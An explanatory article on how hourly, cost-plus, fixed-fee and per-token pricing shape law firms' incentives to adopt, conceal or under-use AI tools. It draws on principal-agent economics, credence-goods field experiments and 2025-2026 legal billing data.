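# How paying for effort affects whether AI is used, hidden or overused

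## What it means to pay for effort

Pay for effort is payment that rises with a measured input to work, such as the hours a lawyer spends or the costs a builder incurs. Pay for outcomes depends on a measured result, such as a lawsuit won or a customer request resolved. Economists have studied the choice between them since the late 1960s, mostly by asking how someone can get good work from a person they cannot watch. The choice also matters now because artificial intelligence (AI) cuts the effort that many tasks take, and a price tied to effort falls when the effort does.

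Suppose a company asks a law firm to review a 60-page supply contract. A lawyer needs ten hours for the job, or four with an AI tool that first reads the contract and marks clauses that look unusual. The firm charges $300 an hour, of which $200 covers salary and overheads, and the tool costs the firm $50 per job. (These figures are invented.) If the firm bills by the hour, using the tool cuts the client's bill from $3,000 to $1,200. If the firm had instead quoted a fixed price of $3,000, the bill would not change and the firm would keep the saving.

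Economists call the party who pays for work the principal and the party who does it the agent. Here the company is the principal and the law firm is the agent. An agent can be a person, a firm or another service provider; software that acts on its own is called an "AI agent". An input measure records what goes into the work, such as hours on a timesheet, and an outcome measure records what comes out of it. Both are imperfect stand-ins, since ten hours on a timesheet may include two spent idle, and a contract that both sides sign may still be a bad one.

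### The forms of pay

A contractor who bills hourly charges a rate multiplied by the hours worked. A time-and-materials contract adds the cost of materials, and its hourly rate includes the contractor's profit. In an example from the Congressional Research Service's *Types of Federal Procurement Contracts* (2026), a guide for the US Congress, a security upgrade to a computer system takes 1,500 hours at $150, 800 hours at $200 and $115,000 of materials, for a total bill of $500,000 under an agreed ceiling of $700,000.

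Under a cost-plus contract, the principal repays the contractor's allowable costs and adds a fee. In one common version, the fee is a fixed sum. If an agency expects a missile detection system to cost $10 million and agrees to a fee of $2 million, the contractor collects the $2 million whether the actual costs are above or below the estimate. According to the federal purchasing rules, such a contract gives the contractor "only a minimum incentive to control costs".

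A fixed fee is a price agreed in advance for a defined piece of work, whatever effort it takes. A contractor who accepts $100 million for a program and spends $90 million on it keeps the remaining $10 million. In some fixed-price contracts, however, much of the payment is for hours. The Congressional Research Service describes a "level-of-effort" contract in which an agency pays a laboratory a fixed $100,000 for a report and 1,000 hours of technicians' time. A laboratory that could write the same report after 600 hours would still owe the other 400.

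Two other forms of payment are tied more closely to outcomes and leave the agent with nothing if the work fails. With a price per resolved case, the principal pays a set sum for each request or dispute the agent settles. With a contingency fee, the agent takes a share of any money the work brings in.

The table applies each form to the contract review, ordered roughly from paying for effort at the top to paying for outcomes at the bottom. It assumes the review is equally good with and without the tool.

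| Form of pay | What sets the bill | Ten hours, no AI | Four hours, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-plus | Allowable costs plus a $1,000 fee | $3,000 | $1,850 |
| Time-and-materials | Hours at $300, plus the tool at cost | $3,000 | $1,250 |
| Hourly billing | Hours at $300 | $3,000 | $1,200 |
| Per-token price | Text the tool reads and writes | No bill | $50 |
| Piece rate | 60 pages at $50 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
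| Fixed fee | The sum agreed | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Price per resolved case | $3,000 once both sides sign | $3,000 or nothing | $3,000 or nothing |
| Contingency fee | 20% of $15,000 recovered from the supplier | $3,000 or nothing | $3,000 or nothing |

The per-token row describes a different bill from the others. The law firm pays it to the company that runs the AI tool, so here the firm is the principal. A token is a chunk of text, often part of a word, and AI companies usually charge for their language models by the number of tokens the models read and write. Magazines have long paid freelance writers by the word in much the same way.

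A piece rate is hard to classify because it pays for output, as pay for outcomes would, but ignores the materials the worker uses to make each unit. In *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2014) gave 35 football makers in Sialkot, Pakistan, a cutting die they had invented to get more pentagons out of each sheet of artificial leather. The die lowers total costs by about 1 percent, in an industry where profit margins average 8 percent. After 15 months, only five firms had used it to make more than 1,000 balls. More than 90 percent of firms in the cluster paid a pure piece rate, so their cutters gained nothing from saving leather. Because the die slowed cutters down at first, using it would have reduced their earnings.

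In some of the firms, the researchers then offered one cutter and one printer a single bonus, worth about a month's wages, for showing the owner that they could use the new die. Of the 13 firms in that group that had not yet adopted the die, five did so, compared with none of the 13 in the comparison group. The numbers are small, although the difference is statistically significant. The result suggests that a modest payment for the neglected part of the job can undo much of the resistance. For the contract review, the equivalent of wasted leather would be anything the client cares about that a price per page leaves out.

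### Why buyers pay for effort

Paying for hours or costs is often reasonable, even when the principal wants outcomes. One common reason is that nobody can say in advance what the job will involve. The lawyer may find that the supply contract refers to four others. The two sides must then renegotiate if they agreed on a fixed fee, whereas a lawyer who bills by the hour can go on to read the other contracts without a new agreement.

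Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, built a model of this choice for construction, and Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2003), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement*, used a simplified form of it. A fixed price gives the builder a reason to keep costs down, which saves the buyer some amount S. But the plans may turn out to be incomplete, with probability p, and haggling over the changes then destroys some value L. A cost-plus contract avoids the haggling and gives up the saving. For a given set of plans, the buyer does better with cost-plus when

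p × L > S.

If haggling over a significant change would waste $400,000 and a fixed price would save $100,000, cost-plus is the better choice when the chance of such a change exceeds one in four. Complex projects cost more to plan fully, so they tend to have a higher chance of significant changes. In the model, fixed prices therefore suit simple jobs and cost-plus suits complicated ones.

In building contracts from Northern California between 1995 and 2000, Bajari and colleagues found that private buyers were more likely to negotiate with a chosen contractor, rather than invite competing bids, when a project was more complex. This supports the model only indirectly, because the finding is about how buyers chose the builder. The link to the form of pay depends on the observation that negotiated contracts are frequently cost-plus, while competitive bids go with fixed prices.

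Another reason is risk, and it begins with moral hazard: the problem that arises when an agent's actions affect the principal but the principal cannot observe them. A client cannot see how carefully the lawyer reads. The obvious cure is to pay according to the result. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, a Nobel lecture that counts a lawyer serving a client among its examples, explains what the cure costs. In its simplest form the model says that the result x equals the agent's effort e plus luck ε:

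x = e + ε.

The principal sees x but cannot tell how much of it came from effort and how much from luck. Pay that depends on x therefore rewards both, and most agents dislike having their income depend on luck. They will accept such a contract only if it pays more on average. A lawyer who would do a job for a guaranteed $3,000 will want better than an even chance of $6,000, so the principal pays for the agent's risk as well as the work. If the agent did not mind risk, the problem would vanish, since the principal could in effect sell the agent the whole venture for a set sum. Large firms mind risk less than single lawyers do, but even they have limits. The Congressional Research Service notes that Boeing has reported growing losses on fixed-price military development programs.

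Holmström also helps to explain why contracts still use input measures alongside outcome measures. In his analysis, an additional signal is worth using in a contract if, and only if, it gives further information about what the agent did. A record of hours can do this, because a lost case is weak evidence of whether the lawyer worked hard. But the record is informative only to the extent that the lawyer keeps it honestly.

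Sometimes the principal cannot judge the result even after the work is done. Economists call something a credence good when the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, trace the term to a 1973 article by Michael Darby and Edi Karni, whose typical example was repair work. The owner of a repaired car can tell that it runs, but not whether it needed a new engine or a small adjustment. Contract review is at least as hard to judge. A badly drafted clause may cause trouble in five years or never, so a client who is told that the contract is sound has little way of knowing whether the lawyer checked it well. The client and lawyer therefore cannot base the price on quality, but the lawyer can at least bill for hours.

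Dulleck and Kerschbamer argue that the likely kind of cheating depends on what the customer can check. If a car owner can confirm only that the car runs, a dishonest garage will make the cheap repair and bill for the expensive one (overcharging). If the owner asks to see the replaced parts, the garage can no longer bill for work it did not do, but it can still replace parts that were sound (overtreatment). If the customer can check neither the work nor the result, the garage may also do too little (undertreatment). With hourly pay, an agent overcharges by reporting more effort than was spent (padding) and overtreats by spending real hours on work the client did not need.

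Paying for effort removes the agent's reason to skimp on hours but gives them a reason to add hours, so moral hazard remains. Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed*, use lawyers' billable hours as a textbook case and see the same incentive in AI services that charge by the token.

Field experiments show that some sellers act on such incentives. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reviews a study in which researchers took computers to Austrian repair shops and told some of them that an insurer would pay. Most of the fraud they found was billing for too much working time. In another study, about 45 percent of taxi drivers took at least a short detour, while 11 percent inflated the fare in other ways. The review lists lawyers among sellers of credence goods, but repair shops and taxis are weak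 evidence of how often law firms pad their bills. Some repair trades publish standard working times so that customers can compare an invoice with the usual hours for the job, but these times are useful only while they reflect the tools the trade currently uses.

### What a measure leaves out

An agent will respond to whatever the principal measures. Two results from the economics of incentives describe how this can go wrong, and they apply to hours and tokens as much as to test scores or sales.

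Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that when an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them, rewarding the measurable ones draws effort away from the others. One of their examples is a builder working on someone's home. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. If the builder is content to do a certain amount of work for a flat wage and does not mind how it is divided, the builder will divide it as the homeowner asks. If the homeowner adds a bonus for finishing early, the builder will move all the hours from careful work to fast work, because each hour moved earns more and takes no extra effort. If a careless job is worthless to the homeowner, the best bonus is zero, even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

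That stark answer depends on the assumption that an hour on one task tires the builder exactly as much as an hour on the other. In a more general version with one measured task and one unmeasured task, the best bonus rate for the measured task is positive or negative according to the sign of

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the principal of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how much harder each task becomes as the agent does more of the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes harder as the agent does more of it. The bonus should be smaller when the tasks compete for the same energy, which makes C₁₂ positive, and larger when work on one makes the other easier, which makes C₁₂ negative. In the contract review, a client who pays for each clause the lawyer flags will get many flags and less thought about whether the deal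 is a good one.

*Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) examines contracts in which the principal cannot base pay on the true objective and has to use another measure. Such contracts generally fall short of the ideal even if the agent does not mind risk, by an amount that depends on how the measure relates to the objective. A measure is useful only so far as the actions that raise it also raise what the principal values. Suppose a client pays a lawyer for each correction to a draft contract. If the draft is sloppy, most corrections help, but if it is clean, the lawyer can earn the same money with changes that don't help the client, such as replacing "shall" with "will".

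Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that their model can reproduce Baker's if one treats acting differently in different circumstances as a choice among several tasks. Baker's version is easier to apply to hours. When a careful review takes ten hours of reading, each hour adds something the client wants, and an eleventh would not. If the AI tool cuts the careful review to four hours, a fifth adds nothing the client wants but still adds $300 to an hourly bill.

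## The argument that hourly pay discourages efficient tools

A firm that bills by the hour earns less on a job when a tool makes the job shorter. Many writers on legal billing conclude that such firms will be slow to use AI. Harrington, in *Show Me the Incentives*, argues that most lawyers who hold back are responding sensibly to the risks and rewards in front of them. The argument needs five premises:

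1. The firm's revenue rises with the hours it bills.
2. AI reduces the hours a job takes.
3. The firm cannot sell all the freed hours to other clients.
4. The firm cannot raise its hourly rate enough to make up the difference.
5. The client cannot tell how few hours the job needed.

If a tool reduces the hours a job takes, and the firm can neither bill the saved hours to other work nor charge more for the remaining ones, it loses money by using the tool. The argument also depends on the client not knowing how long the job needs to take, because a client who knew that four hours were enough would refuse to pay for ten.

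### When the tool pays for itself

Suppose a job takes H hours without the tool and h hours with it. The firm charges r an hour without the tool and r′ with it. Each hour has an avoidable cost c, which is what the firm saves if nobody works that hour. The tool costs k per job, and φ is the share of the freed hours that the firm sells to someone else. The firm makes more money by using the tool if

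(r′ − c)(h + φ(H − h)) − k > (r − c)H.

The right-hand side is the firm's profit on the job without the tool. The left-hand side is its profit with the tool, when it bills the hours the job still needs and the saved hours it resells, and pays for the tool.

A firm that charges $500 an hour and has an avoidable cost of $200 an hour makes $3,000 on the earlier ten-hour contract review without the tool. The tool costs $100 and cuts the job to four hours. The firm then makes $1,100 if it resells none of the six freed hours and $2,900 if it resells all of them, which is still short by the price of the tool. At an unchanged rate, an hourly firm can gain only if the tool brings in more hours of work than it removes.

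To break even, the firm would have to charge $975 an hour if it resold none of the freed hours, about $643 if it resold half and $510 if it resold them all. The $975 figure may be too low for a firm with salaried lawyers. Many firms pay junior lawyers a fixed amount regardless of the hours they bill, as Perlin explains in *How the Billable Hour Can Survive Generative AI* (2025). Such a firm saves nothing in the short run when a lawyer sits idle, and the partners bear the loss because they share the profits. With c at zero, the break-even rate with no resale is $1,275.

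A fixed fee of $5,000 reverses the incentive, because the firm makes $4,100 with the tool and $3,000 without it. The firm keeps the entire saving of $1,100, which is six hours at $200 an hour minus the cost of the tool. Under hourly billing at the old rate, the client's bill falls by $3,000, which is more than the tool saves, and the firm's profit falls by the remaining $1,900. In *Pricing AI-driven legal services*, MacEwen and Stanton doubt that this arrangement can last, since clients will still need firms with enough revenue to maintain their expertise.

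### Four ways to respond

A firm that bills by the hour can respond to the tool in four ways. The table covers the case where the firm resells none of the freed hours.

| Response | Hours worked | Hours billed | Client pays | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the tool unused | 10 | 10 | $5,000 | $3,000 |
| Use it and bill less | 4 | 4 | $2,000 | $1,100 |
| Use it and bill the old hours | 4 | 10 | $5,000 | $4,100 |
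| Use it and raise the rate to $1,000 | 4 | 4 | $4,000 | $3,100 |

A firm that uses the tool but bills for the hours the review used to take is padding its bill, and it earns exactly what it would under the fixed fee. Padding is tempting because the client gets the same review for the same price as before and has no obvious reason to complain. But it is dishonest, whereas a firm that doesn't use the tool can bill truthfully.

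A firm may have other reasons not to use the tool. Harrington mentions invented facts, breaches of confidentiality and public embarrassment, and cites a survey in which lawyers' main worry about AI was its reliability. These worries would be just as serious under a fixed fee, so low use of AI at hourly firms is weak evidence that hourly pay is the cause.

Raising the rate can leave both sides better off. If the client would otherwise pay $5,000, any rate between $975 and $1,250 gives the client a smaller bill and the firm a larger profit. The difficulty is getting the client to agree.

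### Whether the hours fall and who buys them

Perlin, a law professor at Georgetown University, gives a detailed reply to the argument. A law firm's earnings, on this account, are

hours × rate − reductions − expenses,

where reductions are amounts the firm takes off its bills, often because a client objects to them. A fall in hours need not reduce earnings if the other terms change too. AI might do the routine work that clients often refuse to pay for, for example, or allow the firm to hire fewer junior lawyers.

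Perlin also doubts that hours will fall very far. Databases and templates had already taken over much routine legal work, and lawyers rarely draft contracts from scratch. Someone has to check what an AI tool writes, and clients may come to expect more polished work. Some tasks also have a fixed length. Better software won't shorten a seven-hour deposition, in which lawyers question a witness before trial.

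These points make the firm's loss smaller, but they also make the tool less useful. If checking adds three hours to the contract review, the job takes seven hours instead of four. The firm's profit then falls only to $2,000, but the real saving shrinks from $1,100 to $500. Better tools should need less checking, and Perlin cites an experiment in which AI more than doubled lawyers' productivity in some cases. The premise that AI cuts hours looks sound, at least for drafting and document review.

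Perlin also argues that cheaper legal work may create more of it. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as its engines became more efficient, because people found new uses for the cheaper energy. Perlin sees the same pattern in law, where lawyers reviewed more documents after software made it easier to search them for a lawsuit. Lawyers may still have plenty of work to find, since by one estimate 77 percent of matters that could involve a lawyer do not.

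A firm that is turning clients away can fill its freed hours at once, so using the tool costs it only $100 of profit per job. A firm that has to attract new work by charging less needs about 2.7 times as many reviews to make the same profit, because each review now earns it $1,100 instead of $3,000. Demand across the market might grow that much, but a single firm cannot count on getting its share. Perlin also expects some of the extra matters to have lower margins, which would raise the number needed.

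### Whether the rate can rise enough

Perlin offers four reasons why hourly rates may keep rising:

- Competition is limited, partly because the law reserves much of the work for lawyers.
- Some clients take a high price as a sign of quality.
- Wages in professions with slow productivity growth tend to follow wages elsewhere. Musicians need as long to play a Beethoven quartet as they did two centuries ago, but they earn far more.
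- If AI takes over the routine work, lawyers will spend more of their time on the work clients value most.

Only the last of these is a strong answer to the argument. The others would raise the rate whether or not the firm used AI, and a firm without the tool could charge the higher rate for all ten hours. The same is true of recent increases in lawyers' rates, which were outpacing inflation before AI tools became common. Whether hourly pay discourages using the tool depends on how much more a client will pay for an hour of work done with it. Perlin gives the example of a partner who charges $650 for every hour, including hours of simple administration. If AI does the administration, the partner can reasonably ask for more than $650 an hour for the remaining work.

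In an article for Above the Law, a legal news site, Nancy Rapoport and Joseph Tiano worked through this response for a hypothetical group of 24 lawyers. They assumed that the firm would employ half as many junior lawyers, that total hours would fall by about 42 percent and that every hourly rate would rise by half. Revenue would then fall by 1 percent, and profit would rise by 6 percent, from $12.4 million to $13.2 million. The result depends almost entirely on the assumption about rates. Without the rate increase, profit would fall to about $3.7 million. Rates would have to rise by about 46 percent for the firm to keep its old profit.

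Clients may not accept increases on that scale. Perlin quotes a law firm partner who says most clients care only about the final bill. He also quotes a lawyer who thinks clients would balk at $10,000 an hour even if the whole job cost $1,000. A client saves money by choosing a firm that charges $1,000 an hour over one that charges $500 only if the first finishes in less than half the time. The firm can promise this, but the client has little way of checking how long the job would otherwise have taken.

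### What the client can see

In the Austrian computer-repair experiment mentioned earlier, Rudolf Kerschbamer, Daniel Neururer and Matthias Sutter studied how sellers behave when they expect little scrutiny. They bought identical refurbished computers and damaged a memory module in each, so that it would not start and showed a clear error message. Any specialist should have recognized the fault, which takes only 10 to 15 minutes to repair, according to Kerschbamer and Sutter's *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2017). Undercover customers took the computers to 61 shops, about a quarter of those in the country. They told randomly chosen shops that they needed a bill for their insurer, and asked the others only for a bill.

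Of the 61 shops, 58 repaired the computer. The average price was €70.17 for customers who did not mention insurance and €128.68 for those who did, according to the University of Cologne's *Insurance causes costs of services to rise* (2016). Five shops in the insured group made useless extra repairs, but about 70 percent of the price difference came from working time. The 27 bills that listed hours averaged 33 minutes without insurance and 61 minutes with it, for the same repair. When the researchers later surveyed 15 shops, most chose the explanation that insured customers worry less about costs because someone else is paying.

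The experiment compared insured with uninsured customers and showed that the hours on a bill can depend on how closely the seller expects the customer to check it. A company that pays its own legal bills has more reason to check them than an insured computer owner does, so the effect may well be smaller in legal work. The experiment also did not compare hourly pay with a fixed fee, so it cannot show how much padding hourly pay causes.

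A second experiment suggests that clients may not get a better price by mentioning that AI makes the work faster. For *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023) sent computers with loose memory modules to shops in several German cities. Customers who offered no diagnosis paid €38.21 on average. Those who correctly suggested a memory problem paid €44.85, which was not significantly different. Those who wrongly suspected the main circuit board paid €67.10, even after the researchers excluded one bill of €450. Most shops in a later survey said that a wrong guess would not make the repair take longer. Customers who set a limit of €200 paid €86.86, so a client who names a generous budget may also pay more.

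Large companies can find out more about their bills than a customer in a repair shop can. Perlin describes software that checks legal invoices line by line and compares fees across firms. These checks may catch a firm that bills ten hours when others bill four, but if most firms still take ten hours, a ten-hour bill looks normal. Auditing the timesheets wouldn't help either if the firm didn't use the tool, because its lawyers really did work those hours.

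### Competition and reputation

A rival firm can show the client what AI makes possible. Harrington expects pressure from new firms built around AI, which can offer flat fees for particular kinds of work, and from clients who ask why they are still paying the old price. If an hourly firm will lose the client unless it uses the tool, it must choose between a profit of $1,100 and nothing. If using the tool is certain to keep the client and the firm cannot resell any freed hours, adopting it gives a higher expected profit once the chance of losing the client without it exceeds about 63 percent.

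Competition has mixed effects when customers cannot judge the work. Kerschbamer and Sutter describe a laboratory experiment in which some buyers could choose among four sellers, while others were matched with one at random. Choice lowered prices and raised the share of possible trades that took place from 45 to 73 percent. But sellers also provided too little service more often, in 73 percent of cases rather than 53 percent. In a study of 134 German garages, those with more competitors nearby were less likely to charge for repairs they had not done, while those in financial trouble were more likely to. A law firm losing work to cheaper rivals could face both competition and financial trouble.

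In another study that Kerschbamer and Sutter review, the hope of repeat business did little to restrain mechanics. A researcher took a car with several planned defects to garages, sometimes posing as a local looking for a regular mechanic and sometimes as someone about to move away. Over 91 visits, the researcher paid a lower diagnosis fee when posing as a local, $37.70 instead of $59.75, but got no better diagnosis and no lower repair prices.

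Public ratings may be more useful. Kerschbamer and colleagues found that, among 58 computer repair shops in Berlin, those with above-median ratings charged an average of €43.48 for the same repair, compared with €59.52 at the rest. The reviews were mostly about friendliness and whether the repair worked, so customers seem to have identified the cheaper shops without being able to judge the price. Reputation is more likely to discourage law firms from padding their hours than from working slowly, because a firm that spends ten hours reviewing contracts carefully and records them honestly may still have an excellent reputation.

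### The ratchet effect

A fixed fee rewards the firm for using the tool only if the client does not then lower the fee. The ratchet effect is the tendency to hold back efficiency because a good result now leads to a lower price or a higher target later. The classic example is the Soviet factory manager, who could expect a higher production target next year after beating this year's, and so had a reason to produce less than the factory could.

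Suppose the client pays a fixed $5,000 for one contract review, learns that it took four hours and offers $2,000 for the next. A firm that uses the tool makes a profit of $4,100 on the first job and $1,100 on the second, or $5,200 in total. A firm that doesn't use it keeps the $5,000 fee and makes $3,000 on each job, or $6,000 in total. The tool is worth using for a single job, but the firm earns more on average without it if the chance of a second job is above about 58 percent. A long relationship with a client makes this problem worse, even though it should give the firm more reason to protect its reputation.

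MacEwen and Stanton describe an arrangement that has the same effect within a single job. The client agrees to a fixed fee but asks the firm to record its hours, then pays the lower of the fixed fee and the hourly bill. For the contract review, the client would pay $2,000, so the firm would make $1,100, as it would under hourly billing, and would have the same reason to pad its hours.

The client can avoid the problem by letting the firm keep some of the saving. If the fee for later reviews fell only to $4,000, the firm would make $3,100 on each, slightly more than it makes without the tool, and the client would save $1,000. But the client would have to commit to that fee in advance, because once the firm has shown that four hours are enough, the client has a strong incentive to ask for $2,000.

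## Lawyers' bills since generative AI

Most American lawyers now use generative AI, but most of their clients still pay by the hour. In a survey of more than 1,300 legal professionals by 8am, which sells software to law firms, the share using generative AI rose from 31 percent in 2025 to 69 percent in 2026 (Above the Law, 2026). Standard hourly rates account for about 90 percent of legal spending, according to Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market*.

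That is faster than one would expect if hourly pay were a strong deterrent. But the survey counts a lawyer who asks ChatGPT to shorten an email the same as one who uses it to review contracts all day, and neither necessarily loses money if the firm bills fewer hours. Firms' purchases are better evidence of what firms want. In 2025 the average firm in Thomson Reuters' data spent 9.7 percent more on technology than in 2024. Norton Rose Fulbright, a large international firm, holds about 1,000 licenses for AI tools, and two-thirds of its lawyers use the technology regularly, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Billing Emerge as Crossroads for Texas Law Firms and Clients* (2026).

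Lawyers report modest time savings. Of the AI users in 8am's survey, 38 percent save one to five hours a week and 14 percent save six to ten. If the first group saves three hours on average, the second saves eight and everyone else saves none, AI saves the average legal professional, including non-users, about 1.6 hours a week, or 4 percent of a 40-hour week. The effect is much larger for some lawyers. Joe Patrice calculates in Above the Law that a lawyer who charges $300 an hour and loses six to ten billable hours a week would give up between $86,000 and $144,000 a year.

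### Hours, rates and profits

If many firms were losing income on that scale, it should show in their accounts. Thomson Reuters, which also sells AI tools to lawyers, collects financial results from 184 US firms, including 50 of the country's 100 highest-grossing firms (the Am Law 100). The table combines its annual report with its *Law Firm Financial Index Q1 2026* (2026).

| Change from a year earlier | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
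|---|---|---|
| Billable hours worked | +1.9% | +2.7% |
| Billable hours per lawyer | about −1% | −0.4% |
| Average hourly rate | +7.3% | +7.0% |
| Spending on lawyers and other fee earners | +8.2% | +8.1% |

The 2025 figure for hours per lawyer is an estimate based on total hours, which grew by 1.9 percent, and the number of lawyers, which grew by 2.9 percent. The small fall is consistent with AI saving some time, but also with firms hiring ahead of demand. The changes in hours and rates imply that the value of the work firms recorded rose by about 9 percent in 2025, with roughly four-fifths of the growth coming from higher rates. The average firm's profit rose by 13 percent.

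Growth was faster still in the first half of 2026. Among more than 140 firms that report to the bank Wells Fargo, revenue rose by 12.4 percent and hours by 4.8 percent, according to LawFuel's *US Law Firm Revenue Jumps 12.4% in First Half of 2026* (2026). Revenue per hour worked therefore rose by about 7 percent. In January, Thomson Reuters had forecast that demand for legal work would be shrinking by midyear, but by August its *Q2 2026 LFFI* (2026) described demand as on course for its strongest year since 2021.

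The growth in legal work so far has obvious causes other than lower prices, though Perlin's suggestion that cheaper legal work will create more of it may turn out to be right. Thomson Reuters attributes the surge of 2025 to tariffs, new regulation and political upheaval. LawFuel reports that a meaningful part of the extra work in 2026 came from the AI boom itself, since companies that build data centers need lawyers to arrange construction and financing. With this much work available, many firms could probably fill the hours that AI freed with other billable work. The growth also makes the effect of AI hard to see, because rising demand can hide a saving as small as 4 percent.

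Higher rates are the clearest change in the accounts, but they are weak evidence that firms charge more because of AI. The current increases began in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Thomson Reuters found that firms rarely use AI to justify a higher rate. Their leaders worry more about justifying their current rates.

Clients have also avoided rate increases by moving work to cheaper firms. The average standard rate for a lawyer at an Am Law 100 firm passed $1,000 an hour in 2025, compared with about $600 at other firms. Late in the year, hours grew by nearly 5 percent at midsize firms and by less than 2 percent at the Am Law 100. As a result, clients paid less for the average hour of legal work than in 2024, even though the average firm had raised its rates by 7.3 percent.

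Firms have some protection because clients never paid for all the recorded hours. On average, firms collect only 85.6 percent of the value of the time their associates (junior lawyers) record. A firm that spends ten hours of associates' time on the contract review at $500 an hour would collect about $4,280. If AI removed only the hour and a half that the client would have refused to pay for, the firm would still collect $4,280. This does little for a firm whose review shrinks from ten hours to four. But if the saved hours are the ones that clients would not have paid for, it could cover a saving of five hours in a 40-hour week, which is as much as most of the time-savers in 8am's survey report.

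### What a timesheet cannot show

Clio, which sells billing and AI software to law firms, has data on a different part of the market, with many small firms. Its *2026 Legal Trends Report* (2026) projects that the average lawyer will record 42 percent of an eight-hour day as billable in 2026, up from 39 percent in 2025 and 28 percent in 2016. The projected rise from 2025 is about a quarter of an hour a day. It is larger than the average annual rise over the previous nine years, which was a little over one percentage point, but most of the increase since 2016 came before generative AI was in wide use.

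A firm's lawyers might record more billable time because AI does their administrative work and leaves them more hours for clients. They might also be recording time they used to forget. Suppose a lawyer spends four hours a day on clients' work but records only 3.1, leaving out short phone calls and emails. Software that logs these automatically could raise the recorded total to 3.4 even if the lawyer works the same hours. Or some lawyers might do the work faster but still record the hours it used to take. All three would raise Clio's figure in the same way.

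The researchers in the Austrian computer-repair experiment knew how long the repair should take and could compare that with the hours billed, but no dataset on legal billing shows how long the work needed to take. Firms' own information is not much better. BARBRI, a legal training company, interviewed ten leaders at nine firms for research published in August 2026. Almost none of the firms had a reliable way to measure what AI had changed, according to LawFuel's *BigLaw Spent a Fortune on AI. It Still Bills by the Hour* (2026). Nine firms is a small sample, but people who run AI training are well placed to know whether such a measure exists.

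Clio also reports that firms using its AI product earn 8.1 percent more revenue per responsible lawyer than comparable firms that do not, a difference of about $1,800 a month. The software may not account for the whole difference, because firms choose whether to buy it, and those that do may already have more clients, better management or more money to spend. Clio can compare firms of similar size or type, but it cannot account for everything that led some of them to buy the product. In the Sialkot football study, researchers avoided this problem by choosing at random which manufacturers received the new cutting die.

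Clio has an interest in the answer, too. The State Bar of Texas' *2026 Legal Trends for Solo and Small Law Firms* (2026), a page that offers one of Clio's reports, tells readers that AI "could actually be shrinking your revenue" if they still bill by the hour. It recommends changing prices and using specialized legal software, which Clio sells. Clio's interest doesn't make the warning or the 8.1 percent figure wrong, and both could be true of different firms. But they are weaker evidence than the rates and hours in firms' accounts, which are simpler to measure.

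### Who has changed their prices

Large firms are more likely than small ones to have changed their pricing in response to AI. Clio's *Small Law Firms Lag Larger Peers on Using AI to Grow Revenue* reports that 86 percent of solo lawyers and 78 percent of small firms had made no such changes, compared with 51 percent of mid-market firms and 46 percent of the largest firms. Yet 71 percent of solo lawyers and 75 percent of small firms used AI for legal work. Fewer than a third of solo and small firms had increased their revenue with it, but nearly 60 percent of the largest firms had.

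This pattern fits the adoption condition, under which an hourly firm that saves time without changing its rate gains only if the tool brings in more work than it removes. Large firms have had plenty of new work, while a small firm may finish earlier and bill less. But large firms also use more specialized tools and have staff to set prices, so the difference in revenue may have little to do with how firms are paid. A "pricing change" could also mean a higher hourly rate, a new fixed fee or a separate charge for the software.

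Clio's survey of more than 500 legal professionals in Britain and Ireland found that fixed or flat fees covered 53 percent of matters and hourly billing 32 percent (*Legal AI Use Is Widespread in UK&I, But Integration Challenges Remain*, 2026). Clio presents this as a response to AI, but the survey was its first in the region, so it cannot show how much billing had changed. The results are also hard to compare with the American figure of 90 percent, which is a share of money, not of matters. If a firm handles 53 house purchases for a fixed £1,000 each and 32 lawsuits that cost £20,000 each in hourly fees, fixed fees cover most of its matters but less than 8 percent of its income.

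Clio found that 71 percent of clients prefer fixed fees, but large companies may find that preference harder to act on. According to Thomson Reuters, corporate legal departments want law firms to propose new ways of charging, while the firms complain that clients convert every proposal back into hours. A firm can spend months working out a fixed price and then have the client's purchasing department divide it by the estimated hours and compare the result with last year's hourly rate.

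### What lawyers may charge for

In July 2024, the American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' association, issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. Under the opinion, a lawyer who bills by the hour must bill for the time actually spent. A firm that completes the contract review in four hours can therefore bill for only four, however long the job used to take. ABA opinions are advisory, and the states set the binding rules.

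Texas followed in February 2025, when the state bar's ethics committee released Opinion 705 (Texas Bar Practice, *Ethics and Professional Responsibility*). According to Ezel's summary, *Texas Ethics Opinion 705* (2025), lawyers there may not charge hourly clients for time that AI saved, but they may pass on the cost of each use of a tool without adding a profit. Bloomberg Government reports similar guidance from California and New Jersey, and notes that the Texas committee gave firms little help with how to account for AI in their bills. AZA Law, a Houston firm of about 60 lawyers, treats its AI subscription as overhead for now.

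AI subscriptions are cheap compared with lawyers' time. Greg Lambert of the law firm Jackson Walker estimated that firms pay between $50 and $350 a month for each lawyer. Associates at the largest US firms charge an average of $798 an hour, so even a $350 subscription costs less than half an hour of an associate's time. The subscription would therefore cost a firm far less than the billing it would lose if it couldn't resell the hours the tool frees.

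A ban on billing for saved time forbids padding, but it does not make a firm use AI. An honest firm with no other work for its lawyers still earns the most by working slowly, unless it can raise its rate. The ban is also hard to enforce, because the client usually has only the lawyer's own record of the time. Clients may not know that the lawyer used AI. In Clio's survey of Britain and Ireland, 81 percent of firms said they disclosed AI use at least occasionally, but only 7 percent of clients could recall a lawyer volunteering that information.

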